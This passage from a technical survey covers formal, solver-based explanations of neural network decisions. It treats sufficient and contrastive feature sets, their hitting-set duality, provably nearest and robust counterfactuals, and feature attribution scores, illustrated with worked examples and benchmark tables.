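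Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004 for contradictory sets of constraints. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) adapted it to explanations in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, and VeriX+ includes a version that needs fewer queries. If the first half of the list cannot be freed, QuickXplain tries to free the whole second half before it splits either half. In the example network, with the list 1, 2, 3, the first half is {1, 2}, and freeing it fails because feature 3 is not sufficient alone. Freeing {3} succeeds. The algorithm then tries features 1 and 2 separately, both attempts fail, and the result is {1, 2}. The deletion algorithm ended with {1, 3} on the same list because it tested feature 2 before feature 3. QuickXplain can thus depart from the given order and free a large block that would otherwise be tested too late to be freed. It needs up to 2(m − 1) queries for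 m features, or 1,566 for a 784-pixel image.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on the first 100 test images of the handwritten digits, the traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They left out images for which every pixel could become free. The radius was 5 per cent for digits and 1 per cent for the others. Both VeriX+ columns in the table give results for the order from bound propagation.

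| Network | VeriX: pixels, seconds | VeriX+ with binary search | VeriX+ with QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7, 92 | 179.5, 28 | 179.0, 32 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7, 439 | 100.8, 42 | 100.6, 47 |
| Signs, fully connected | 529.4, 615 | 333.6, 150 | 333.4, 196 |
| Signs, convolutional | 569.0, 1,898 | 355.8, 251 | 355.3, 330 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 588.9, 438 | 465.8, 239 | 465.7, 317 |
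| Photographs, convolutional | 664.8, 1,617 | 553.5, 371 | 552.8, 482 |

The new order accounts for nearly all the reduction in the size of explanations. It shortened explanations of traffic signs by more than a third, but those of digits by only about 4 or 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible. QuickXplain helped noticeably only with the old order, where it cut explanations for the fully connected sign network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the new order, it saved less than one pixel on average and took 13 to 33 per cent longer than binary search.

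Part of the time saving comes from a simpler change to how rival classes are ordered. With ten classes, a query has to rule out nine rivals, and VeriX did so in no particular order. VeriX+ starts with the rival that scores highest on the given input. If a counterexample exists, it probably belongs to that class, and finding it there makes the other eight checks unnecessary. For the convolutional sign network, this change alone reduced the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

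All six networks have only 20 ReLUs each, according to the published specifications. Better search reduces how often the verifier has to run, but it cannot make up for a verifier that fails on a larger network. De Palma and colleagues have since reached much larger networks, partly by combining batch tests with single tests and reusing work between queries.

Wu and colleagues also found that the size of an explanation may help detect wrong answers. For the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. On samples in which half the answers were wrong, a classifier that combined size with the network's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82 per cent accuracy for digits and 73 per cent for signs. Size alone did about as well as confidence alone, but finding a minimal explanation takes many calls to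 a verifier, whereas the network outputs its confidence without extra computation.

### Finding a smallest explanation

None of these methods guarantees a smallest explanation, because each goes through the features in one order, and another order might have led to fewer features. There are too many orders to try them all, so Ignatiev and colleagues use the counterexamples to narrow down the candidate explanations.

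Suppose a counterexample x differs from the given input only in features 2 and 3. Every sufficient set must then contain feature 2 or feature 3, since otherwise x would match the given input on all the fixed features and still receive another class. The algorithm collects these requirements in a list. In each round it picks a set with as few features as possible that includes at least one feature from every entry, known as a minimum hitting set, and asks the verifier whether it is sufficient. If not, the new counterexample adds another entry. For the example network at (1, 1, 1), the search could go as follows:

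| Round | Requirements so far | Candidate | Counterexample | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no features | (0, 0, 0) | 1 or 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 or 3 | {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | also 2 or 3 | {2} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | also 1 | {1, 2} | none | – |

The candidate {1, 2} is sufficient, and no smaller set can be, because every sufficient set must meet all the requirements and no single feature does. Counterexamples that change few features are the most useful. If the solver had returned (0, 1, 0) in round 3, the new requirement would have been "1 or 3", and {3} would still have been a candidate.

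The search always ends, because each new requirement rules out the candidate that produced it. But it can take exponentially many rounds, and finding each new candidate is a hard problem. In the 2018 experiments, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset, the search finished on nine of the twelve datasets. On those nine, the smallest explanations contained 52.6 per cent of the features on average. The deletion algorithm's average on the same nine works out at about 58 per cent; its published average of 60.5 per cent covers all twelve. The reduction was modest, and the search took between 2 and 48 times as long per record as the deletion algorithm. It didn't finish for any digit image within an hour.

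Bassan and Katz (2022) find an explanation that may not be the smallest and calculate how far from the smallest it could be. One process runs the deletion algorithm, using the attribution method LIME to choose the order in which to test features. The size of its current set is an upper limit on the size of the smallest explanation. A second process looks for single features that can each flip the decision alone. Every sufficient set must contain all of these features. The process then looks for pairs of features that can flip the decision only together, and every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each pair. The number of single features, plus the fewest features needed to include at least one from each pair, is a lower limit on the size of the smallest explanation.

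In the example network, changing feature 1 alone can flip the decision, and so can changing features 2 and 3 together. The lower limit on the size of an explanation is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. The deletion algorithm found a set of two features, so this set is a smallest explanation. Finding the lower limit took four queries, three for the single features and one for the pair. A 784-pixel image can have up to 306,936 pairs to check.

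The second process also saves the first some work, because a feature that can change the decision by itself needs no further test. Bassan and Katz found that another shortcut was more effective for showing that features must stay in the explanation. They hold the freed features at their values from an earlier counterexample and let one more feature vary. If the class can still change, that feature must be in the explanation. The query is easy because almost all the features are fixed.

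They tested the method over the whole input domain with networks of 30 and 10 hidden units, using the 100 digits and the 100 pictures of clothing for which the networks' confidence was lowest. After one hour, the explanations for digits were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible. For clothing, the text gives this ratio as 1.19 and the table as 1.23. Only 16 per cent of the digit runs finished within the hour, so the algorithm might still have reduced most of the digit explanations. The sets were on average 9.7 per cent smaller than those found by checking features one by one with the same verifier and in the same order.

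Grouping the features makes the search much faster. Bassan and Katz divide each image into patches of neighbouring pixels, and the algorithm fixes or frees a whole patch at a time. With patches, all the digit runs finished, in 115 seconds on average. The pixels in the chosen patches still form a sufficient set, but not necessarily a minimal one. If features 2 and 3 of the example network formed one group, freeing the group would flip the decision, so the algorithm would keep all three features instead of two. On the digits, the limit on the explanation's size relative to the smallest pixel explanation rose from 1.61 to 5.13. Bassan and Katz consider the patches easier to understand, based on looking at sample images rather than on tests with users.

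## Which changes flip the decision, and how do they relate to the features that suffice?

A contrastive explanation lists features that can be changed to flip the decision, but not the values they would need. A counterfactual gives those values, because it is a concrete input with another class, usually the nearest such input to the given one. For the example network's "yes" at (1, 1, 1), {1} and {2, 3} are contrastive explanations. Lowering x1 to 0.7 brings the score to 0, so (0.7, 1, 1) is a counterfactual. Lowering x2 and x3 together to 0.2 also brings the score to 0, so (1, 0.2, 0.2) is another.

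An adversarial example is also a changed input that gets a different class, but the new class must be wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the difference with a rejected loan applicant. In one counterfactual, she would have got the loan if her salary were 5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. In the adversarial version, she gets it by declaring two more pets than she has.

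Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which some researchers treat as the same thing because the same optimisation problem can produce both. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that is always right. For a picture of a 3, the nearest picture that this classifier calls a 9 really is a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A solver cannot make this distinction because its query does not contain the true class.

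Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as near as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance. If a loan counterfactual also changed the applicant's gender, and gender made no difference to the model, she would wrongly think her gender was part of the cause. Even a nearest counterfactual can include such unnecessary changes. If distance is the largest change to any feature, (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) is as near to (1, 1, 1) as (0.7, 1, 1) is, although only the change to x1 matters. The changed features always include a contrastive explanation, but may include other features too. If distance is instead the number of changed features, a nearest counterfactual changes exactly the features of a smallest contrastive explanation.

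The terminology is not settled. *Why This and Not That* (2025) uses "contrastive" for answers to "Why P, but not Q?" and calls the older formal definition counterfactual. De Palma and colleagues use "counterfactual" to describe certain features instead of inputs.

### The two kinds of explanation determine each other

A hitting set, which contains at least one element of every set in a collection, is minimal if removing any element breaks this property. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that for any single decision:

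The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

Their proof relies on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result on diagnosing faulty systems. The given feature values contradict the requirement that the network predict another class. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of these values that is enough to produce the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) instead gives a direct argument using hitting sets, which is short for ordinary inputs.

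The first half follows because a set of features is sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. Suppose S is sufficient but shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C. Changing the features in C leaves S fixed, so it cannot flip the decision, which contradicts the definition of C. Now suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input x agrees with the given input on S but receives a different decision. Changing the features where the two inputs differ can flip the decision, and dropping the unnecessary ones leaves a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

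The second half works the same way. If changing the features in C can flip the decision, C must share a feature with every abductive explanation, because otherwise one of them would stay fixed and guarantee the class. If changing the features in C cannot flip the decision, the features outside C are sufficient, so they contain an abductive explanation that shares no feature with C.

In the example network, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3. The minimal such sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are the original two, {1} and {2, 3}.

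The proof makes no assumption about the allowed region, so the duality also holds within a radius. With a radius of 0.5, x2 and x3 cannot fall far enough to flip the decision, even together. The only contrastive explanation is then {1}, which is also the only abductive explanation.

Marques-Silva notes that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. This is because each explanation of one kind is a minimal hitting set of the explanations of the other kind, so each of its features is needed to hit at least one of them and must belong to it. The features that can flip the decision alone, which Bassan and Katz counted for their lower limit, are exactly those in every abductive explanation, since a feature found in all of them hits them all by itself.

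### Enumerating both kinds together

One way to list all abductive explanations is to find every contrastive explanation first and then compute their minimal hitting sets. Ignatiev and colleagues use an algorithm that finds both kinds in one search. It extends the hitting-set search for a smallest abductive explanation by continuing after the first is found. Each new candidate is a smallest set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and contains none of the abductive explanations found so far.

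If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm reduces it to a contrastive explanation. It starts with the changed features free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each fixed only if the decision can still flip. If the solver proves that the candidate is sufficient, the candidate is an abductive explanation without further tests, because any smaller part of it would contain no feature from at least one known contrastive explanation and so could not be sufficient.

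For the example network at (1, 1, 1), the run could look like this:

| Round | Candidate | Solver's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no features | counterexample (0, 0, 0) | contrastive: {2, 3} |
| 2 | {2} | counterexample (0, 1, 0) | contrastive: {1} |
| 3 | {1, 2} | sufficient | abductive: {1, 2} |
| 4 | {1, 3} | sufficient | abductive: {1, 3} |
| 5 | none left | – | – |

When no candidate is left, both lists are complete. If the algorithm had missed a contrastive explanation C, the set of features outside C would still be a candidate. This set hits every known contrastive explanation, because none of them lies wholly inside C, and it contains no abductive explanation, because it is not sufficient for the decision.

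Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the number of solver calls needed to find a contrastive explanation grows only logarithmically with the number of features, whereas every known method for finding an abductive explanation can need a number of calls proportional to the number of features. Contrastive explanations need fewer calls because a solver can look for a counterexample that changes at most k features, and a binary search can find the smallest k for which one exists. Each of these queries is harder than an ordinary one, though, because the solver also has to choose which features to change. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) adds that computing contrastive explanations and then finding a minimum hitting set of them is often faster than searching for a smallest abductive explanation directly.

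Ignatiev and colleagues tested the joint algorithm on tree ensembles, not neural networks. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each model had 50 trees per class, and they used an SMT solver to answer the queries. The table gives averages per decision.

| Dataset | Abductive: number, size | Contrastive: number, size | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4, 5.3 | 11.9, 2.4 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
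| Lending (bad loans) | 1.8, 1.9 | 2.0, 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4, 6.4 | 21.1, 2.6 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2.5, 3.8 | 4.6, 1.5 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit) | 59.2, 7.5 | 66.8, 3.6 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (ten words) | 8.1, 4.6 | 10.6, 2.3 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

On all six datasets, the contrastive explanations were more numerous but smaller than the abductive ones. The slowest decision to explain, in the German credit data, took 193 seconds. Each solver call would be slower for a neural network with many ReLUs, and there can be exponentially many explanations of both kinds, so these times are little guide to how long image networks would take.

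A partial list can still be useful. In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to distinguish real handwritten digits from fake ones made by a generative network. For one real digit, they listed the first 2,000 contrastive explanations, smallest first. Many consisted of a single pixel at the edge of the image. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use them to identify fakes.

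### Rules for the network as a whole

An earlier duality concerns the whole function instead of one input. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) compares prime implicants, the minimal sets of feature values that force a given class, with the minimal sets that rule out that class. The paper calls the second kind counterexamples, but this report uses that word in a different sense.

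If the example network accepts only 0 and 1, two rules force "yes" (x1 = x2 = 1, or x1 = x3 = 1) and two force "no" (x1 = 0, or x2 = x3 = 0). Each "yes" rule contradicts each "no" rule in at least one feature, because an input that matched both would get two classes. Given all the rules for one class, one can compute the rules for the other by finding the minimal consistent sets of values that contradict every given rule.

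The "no" rules can also be used to find the nearest input with another class. For each rule, we change the given input only where it conflicts with the rule, then choose the result with the fewest changes. At (1, 1, 1), the rule x1 = 0 requires one change and the rule x2 = x3 = 0 requires two, so (0, 1, 1) is nearest. At (1, 1, 0), the second rule requires only x2 to change, since x3 is already 0. The contrastive explanations for this input are {1} and {2}, and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}. The paper calls the nearest input with another class an adversarial example, but its definition does not depend on the true class, so in Freiesleben's terms it is a counterfactual.

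Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated the result on small ReLU networks that distinguish a 5 from a 6, using a MILP solver to answer the queries. They made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary, 20 pixels for one image of a 5 and 7 pixels for one of a 6. For the 5, with the pixels outside the patch fixed, fixing any one of the 20 pixels at its original value was enough to guarantee a "5". The only way to get a "6" was to turn the whole patch white. The same was true of the 6 and its 7 pixels, except that all of them had to turn black. They presented the experiment as a demonstration of the duality, not as a test of speed.

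### Finding a provably nearest counterfactual

The usual search for a counterfactual minimises a weighted sum of two terms, the distance from the given input and the gap between the network's output and the desired one. Gradient descent on this sum can end at a counterfactual that is farther from the input than necessary, or find none at all. In the example network, it finds none from (1, 1, 1) if x1 cannot change. Small changes to x2 or x3 don't affect the score there, because the second and third units cancel. The gradient for both features is therefore zero and the search never moves, even though (1, 0.2, 0.2) is a counterfactual.

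A solver avoids this problem because it reasons about the whole region. An SMT solver can check whether any input of another class lies within distance d. In the example, with the largest change as the distance, such an input exists for d = 0.5 but not for d = 0.25. Each further query halves the interval containing the smallest distance, and the search converges on 0.3. Each negative answer proves that no counterfactual exists within the distance tested. When the search stops at a chosen precision, the distance to the closest counterfactual found is therefore provably within that precision of the minimum. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2020.

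A MILP solver can minimise the distance directly, which is the approach that Kiarash Mohammadi and colleagues took for neural networks in 2021. The program contains the network's encoding, the condition g ≤ 0, and a variable dᵢ for the change in each feature:

minimise d1 + d2 + d3, with dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢ ≥ vᵢ − xᵢ

In the example, the solver splits the third ReLU into its two cases. If the unit is active, the score is 2·x1 − 1.4, so x1 must fall to 0.7, a change of 0.3. If it is inactive, x2 + x3 is at most 1, which requires a distance of at least 1 from the original input. The nearest counterfactual is therefore (0.7, 1, 1). If the solver runs out of time, it can still use its lower bound on the distance to report how far its best input might be from the optimum.

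Tjeng and colleagues measured robustness by finding the smallest change that alters a class. The size of that change is the distance to the nearest counterfactual, and no smaller change can flip the decision, so a tool built to find the nearest counterfactual can also measure robustness, and vice versa.

Users can add constraints to the query, for example that age stays fixed, income only rises, or the number of loans is a whole number. If x1 cannot change in the example network, the nearest counterfactual by largest change is (1, 0.2, 0.2), at a distance of 0.8. If distance is the sum of the changes, (1, 0.4, 0) is just as near. A proof that a counterfactual is nearest therefore applies only to the chosen distance measure. If a unit of change in x1 counted ten times as much as one in x2 or x3, lowering x1 to 0.7 would give a distance of 3, compared with 1.6 for lowering x2 and x3.

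Sometimes no nearest counterfactual exists. At (0.7, 1, 1), the class is "no", and any increase in x1, however small, changes it to "yes", so there is always a nearer counterfactual than the one chosen. Solvers handle this by requiring the new score to exceed zero by a small margin.

### Counterfactuals that survive small changes

A nearest counterfactual is fragile because it lies on or next to the decision boundary. Suppose an applicant follows the advice to move to (0.7, 1, 1), but meanwhile an update changes the network's constant from −2.4 to −2.39. The score there is now 0.01, so the decision is "yes" again.

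Junqi Jiang and colleagues proposed a formal guarantee against this in 2023. They replace each weight and constant with an interval that contains every value it could take after a small update. The verifier must then prove that the counterfactual keeps its new class for every network within those intervals.

Suppose that the three output weights and the constant in the example can each change by up to 0.05, while the hidden units stay the same. At (x1, 1, 1), the three hidden units produce x1, 2 and 1, so the highest possible score is

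2·x1 − 1.4 + 0.05·(x1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 2.05·x1 − 1.2

This is still positive at x1 = 0.7, so the nearest counterfactual fails the test. At x1 = 0.58, it is −0.011, and every network in the family answers "no". The certified counterfactual therefore changes x1 by 0.42, compared with 0.3 for the nearest one. If the hidden weights can change too, each unit's output becomes a range, and the verifier has to carry these ranges through the layers.

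The guarantee covers small changes to the weights, not small changes in behaviour. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes many weights without changing the function the network computes. Retraining from scratch can move the weights far beyond any useful interval.

Other work certifies that a counterfactual still holds under small changes to the input, because an applicant may follow the advice only approximately. The verifier must prove that every input within some distance of the counterfactual has the new class. In the example, (0.6, 1, 1) passes for changes of up to 0.1 in each feature, because x1 never rises above 0.7.

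### Explanations aimed at one alternative class

With more than two classes, a user may care about one particular alternative. For a self-driving car, mistaking a stop sign for a "60" speed limit is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. The contrastive definition then requires that the features can change the class to a chosen class t, rather than just any other class. To find such a set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with every feature free and the class set to t, then fix features at their given values as long as t remains reachable.

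The duality still holds for these targeted explanations, by the same proof as above, if we weaken "sufficient" to mean "enough to rule out class t". Their minimal hitting sets are not abductive explanations, because they rule out only t and a third class could still win.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. Their tool, ViTaX, returns a set A of features with a proof that, if only these features change, each by at most ε, class t does not overtake the original class y. This requires y's lowest possible score under these changes to be higher than t's highest. Wang and colleagues call the result a semifactual, meaning a statement of the form "even if these features change this much, the network doesn't prefer t."

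The method uses the gradient to rank the features by how strongly each affects the score of t, strongest first. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of features from the top of the ranking that can be freed with the proof succeeding. For 784 pixels, this takes about ten calls to the verifier, whereas VeriX makes one call per pixel.

Fixing the features outside A rules out t within the radius. A itself is neither a sufficient set nor a contrastive explanation. In the example network, with "no" as the target, the result depends heavily on the ranking. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient ranks feature 1 first. With ε = 0.4, changing feature 1 alone can flip the decision, so the search returns the empty set, even though features 2 and 3 could both change by 0.4 with the score still at 0.6.

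Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets:

| | Digits: ViTaX | Digits: VeriX | Signs: ViTaX | Signs: VeriX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the set | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Seconds | 12 | 700 | 47 | 1,536 |
| Fidelity | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Class kept when only the set is fixed | 97% | 99% | 70% | 93% |

The difference in time is real, but the set sizes aren't comparable, because a VeriX set lists the pixels that have to stay fixed and a ViTaX set lists pixels that can safely change. A smaller ViTaX set therefore gives a weaker guarantee. In a test on a smaller digit network, an approximate verifier returned 111 pixels and an exact one returned 130, because the approximate verifier could prove less. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count fewer pixels as better.

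Fidelity measures how far the worst permitted change to the set raises the score of t, with a penalty if other classes score higher. The measure favours ViTaX because ViTaX selects pixels for their effect on t and VeriX does not. For the last row, Wang and colleagues fixed the pixels in the set and replaced the others with pixels from images of class t. On traffic signs, the network switched to t in 30 per cent of these trials with the ViTaX set, which confirms that the set does not suffice for the decision.

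The proof also does not rule out that a third class overtakes y while t stays behind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to the other classes when their scores are close together. A failed proof does not mean that t can win. If y's score ranges from 3 to 5 and t's from 2 to 4, the ranges overlap, but y may still be ahead by 1 at every input.

For larger networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, ViTaX took less than 70 seconds per digit on average over 10 images. These runs used a different verifier, CP-Star, for which Wang and colleagues cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the guarantees for the larger networks are probably statistical, not the proofs that the definitions above require.

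## Which of the many valid explanations should be reported?

The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both valid explanations for the example network's "yes" at (1, 1, 1), and only the solver's traversal order determines which one the user sees. Reporting both is easy when there are only two, but the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Features 2 and 3 of the example network form a pair in which either feature, at full value, makes the other superfluous. A larger network could have m such pairs, a1 and b1 up to am and bm, and the score

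h = min(a1 + b1, 1) + … + min(am + bm, 1) − m + 0.5

Each minimum can be computed with two ReLUs, as before. When every feature is 1, the score is 0.5 and the class is "yes". A pair keeps contributing 1 as long as at least one of its features is fixed. If both are free, its contribution can drop to 0, which is enough to flip the decision. An abductive explanation therefore contains exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2ᵐ explanations, which is 1,024 for 10 pairs and more than a million for 20.

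The contrastive explanations of the same decision are the m pairs, so this short list completely describes the long list of abductive explanations. For other decisions, both lists are long. A network with 20 features and the score x1 + … + x20 − 9.5 outputs "yes" when every feature is 1. Any 10 features form an abductive explanation of that decision, which gives 184,756 of them, and any 11 form a contrastive explanation, which gives 167,960.

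Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use a loan rule to show what a single explanation can leave out. The rule approves applicants who meet any of three conditions: they are over 20 and want the money for education, they have a credit score above 700, or they have more than 50,000 in the bank. Someone who meets all three has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender reports only the first, the applicant cannot tell that the credit score was enough by itself.

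An applicant who sees one explanation can conclude only that each listed feature belongs to some explanation and that no unlisted feature belongs to all of them. A lender that would rather not mention age could take advantage of this. If at least one explanation omits age, all the other features together are sufficient, so the deletion algorithm will free age whenever it tests age first and will return a correct explanation that omits it.

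### Necessary and relevant features

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties that don't depend on which explanation the solver finds. A feature is necessary if every abductive explanation contains it, and relevant if at least one does. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 is necessary, while features 2 and 3 are relevant but not necessary. Some decisions have no necessary features. One of the paper's example classifiers returns 1 when at least two of its first three features are 1, and ignores a fourth. When all four are 1, the first three are relevant, none is necessary, and the fourth is irrelevant.

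A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision, so testing a feature takes one verifier query. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) note in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that a feature with only a few possible values needs no verifier, because one can run the network on each value. For a 784-pixel image with 256 grey levels, testing every pixel takes at most 199,920 runs. For continuous features, trying values can reveal a flip, but only a verifier can prove that there is none.

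Relevance is harder to test. Huang and colleagues prove that if a set is sufficient, but stops being sufficient without feature t, then every abductive explanation inside that set contains t. Two queries on such a set can therefore confirm that t is relevant. In the example network, {1, 2} is such a set for feature 2, because {1, 2} is sufficient and {1} is not. The full set {1, 2, 3} doesn't show whether feature 2 is relevant, because it remains sufficient without feature 2.

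The hard part is finding such a set or proving that none exists. Running the deletion algorithm with t last in the order often finds one, but can fail. In Bassan and Katz's small network, where the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3}, testing the features in the order 2, 3, 1 leaves {3}, although feature 1 is relevant.

A complete search can use each failed candidate to rule out others. If a candidate set is not sufficient, later candidates must include at least one of the features that the counterexample changed. If the set is sufficient even without t, later candidates must leave out at least one of its other features. Marques-Silva reports that a search by refinement decided relevance for random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, orders of magnitude faster than encoding the whole question directly.

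Huang and colleagues show that, for neural networks, testing relevance is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable by guessing a candidate and checking it with a solver for NP problems. They also prove that testing relevance is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises. The example network is monotonic, and checking whether a set of features suffices takes one evaluation of it, so relevance can be hard to decide even when sufficiency is easy to check.

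A proof that a feature is irrelevant applies to only one decision. At (0, 1, 1), the example network outputs "no" whatever the values of features 2 and 3, so both are irrelevant there. If an auditor proves that gender is irrelevant to one applicant's refusal, gender may still affect the decision on the next applicant.

### Scoring features by the explanations that contain them

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, avoid choosing an explanation by giving each feature a score:

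ffa(i) = (number of abductive explanations containing i) / (number of abductive explanations)

This formal feature attribution is 1 for feature 1 of the example network and 1/2 for features 2 and 3. Necessary features always score 1 and irrelevant ones 0, so computing the scores is at least as hard as deciding relevance.

Yu and colleagues give the example of a small boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 a year. One person's prediction has two abductive explanations, {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education scores 1 because it is in both, and the other two features score 1/2 because each is in only one. LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) both gave weight to a "relationship" feature that is in neither explanation, and neither method showed that education matters most.

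Biradar and colleagues independently proposed three scores, two adapted from measures of voting power and one from a measure of causal responsibility. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain a feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but gives an explanation with k features a weight of 1/k. The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the feature. Applied to the example network and the loan decision, the scores are:

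| Decision and features | Formal feature attribution | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: feature 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Network: features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loan: credit score, bank balance | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan: age, purpose | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Plain counting ranks age and the credit score equally, although the credit score suffices alone and age does not. Responsibility distinguishes the two but gives all three network features the same score, even though only feature 1 is necessary. The Deegan-Packel index separates the features in both cases. But it would give the same score to a feature that suffices alone and one that appears in ten explanations of ten features each.

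Biradar and colleagues justify each index with a list of properties and a proof that no other score satisfies all of them. The two counting indices, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, share three properties. Renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, a feature in no explanation scores 0, and a feature's score never falls if it keeps all its explanations, whether or not it gains more. The fourth property fixes the sum of the scores, which must equal the combined size of all the explanations for Holler-Packel and the number of explanations for Deegan-Packel. Since these totals come from the indices themselves, the proofs clarify what each index assumes but give little reason to prefer one. Biradar and colleagues don't recommend one over the others.

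They also prove that no scoring method can have the first three properties and always give scores that add up to 1. Suppose a decision's only explanation is {1, 2}. Features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. If another decision has the explanations {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 still belong to the same explanations, so they must keep their scores. By the same reasoning, features 3 and 4 score 1/2 each, so the total is 2.

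Formal feature attribution lacks the third property because it divides by the number of explanations. Suppose ten interchangeable features replace feature 3 in the example network, so the score becomes 2·x1 + min(x2 + … + x12, 1) − 2.4. There are now eleven explanations, each containing feature 1 and one other feature. Feature 2's attribution falls from 1/2 to 1/11, although {1, 2} is still the only explanation that contains it. Comparing attributions across decisions can therefore mislead, although they can still rank the features of one decision.

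### Estimating the scores from a partial list

All these scores require the complete list of abductive explanations. When listing them all takes too long, Yu and colleagues stop early and compute the shares from the explanations found so far. They use joint enumeration but target contrastive explanations, because this produces many varied abductive explanations early. This swaps the roles of the two kinds of explanation, so each candidate is now a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every abductive explanation found so far. If freeing these features cannot flip the decision, the deletion algorithm reduces the remaining features to a new abductive explanation. Otherwise, the candidate is a contrastive explanation.

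In the example network, the first candidate is the empty set. Freeing nothing cannot flip the decision, so the algorithm reduces the full set to, say, {1, 3}. The estimated attributions are then 1, 0 and 1. If the next candidate is {3}, freeing it cannot flip the decision either, so the algorithm gets {1, 2} from the remaining features. The estimates become 1, 1/2 and 1/2. These are already exact, but the algorithm still has to find {1} and {2, 3} to prove that the list is complete.

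Later in a run, most candidates turn out to be contrastive explanations, and new abductive ones become rare. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) therefore switches to enumerating abductive explanations directly when the rate of new ones drops. It also shows that computing the exact attributions from a complete list of contrastive explanations is #P-hard, even if each explanation has only two features. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

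Computing an attribution can be as hard as counting abductive explanations. If a collection of contrastive pairs has N abductive explanations, we can add a feature z that forms a pair with every other feature. Only one explanation then omits z, because it must contain all the other features. The explanations that include z only have to hit the original pairs, so there are N of them. The attribution of z is therefore N/(N + 1), which determines N, and nobody knows a fast general method for computing N when the pairs overlap. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the explanations that contain a given feature is #P-complete even for a single decision tree, where relevance is easy to decide.

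### Experiments on tree ensembles

Neither Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey nor Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on neural networks. Yu and colleagues used boosted trees for tabular data and images, and logistic regression to predict software defects. For images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, they could list every explanation and compute exact attributions. For each task, the table gives the sum of the absolute differences from these exact values over all 100 pixels, averaged over 15 images.

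| Task | LIME | SHAP | Partial list, 10 seconds | Partial list, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 2.67 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 1.64 |

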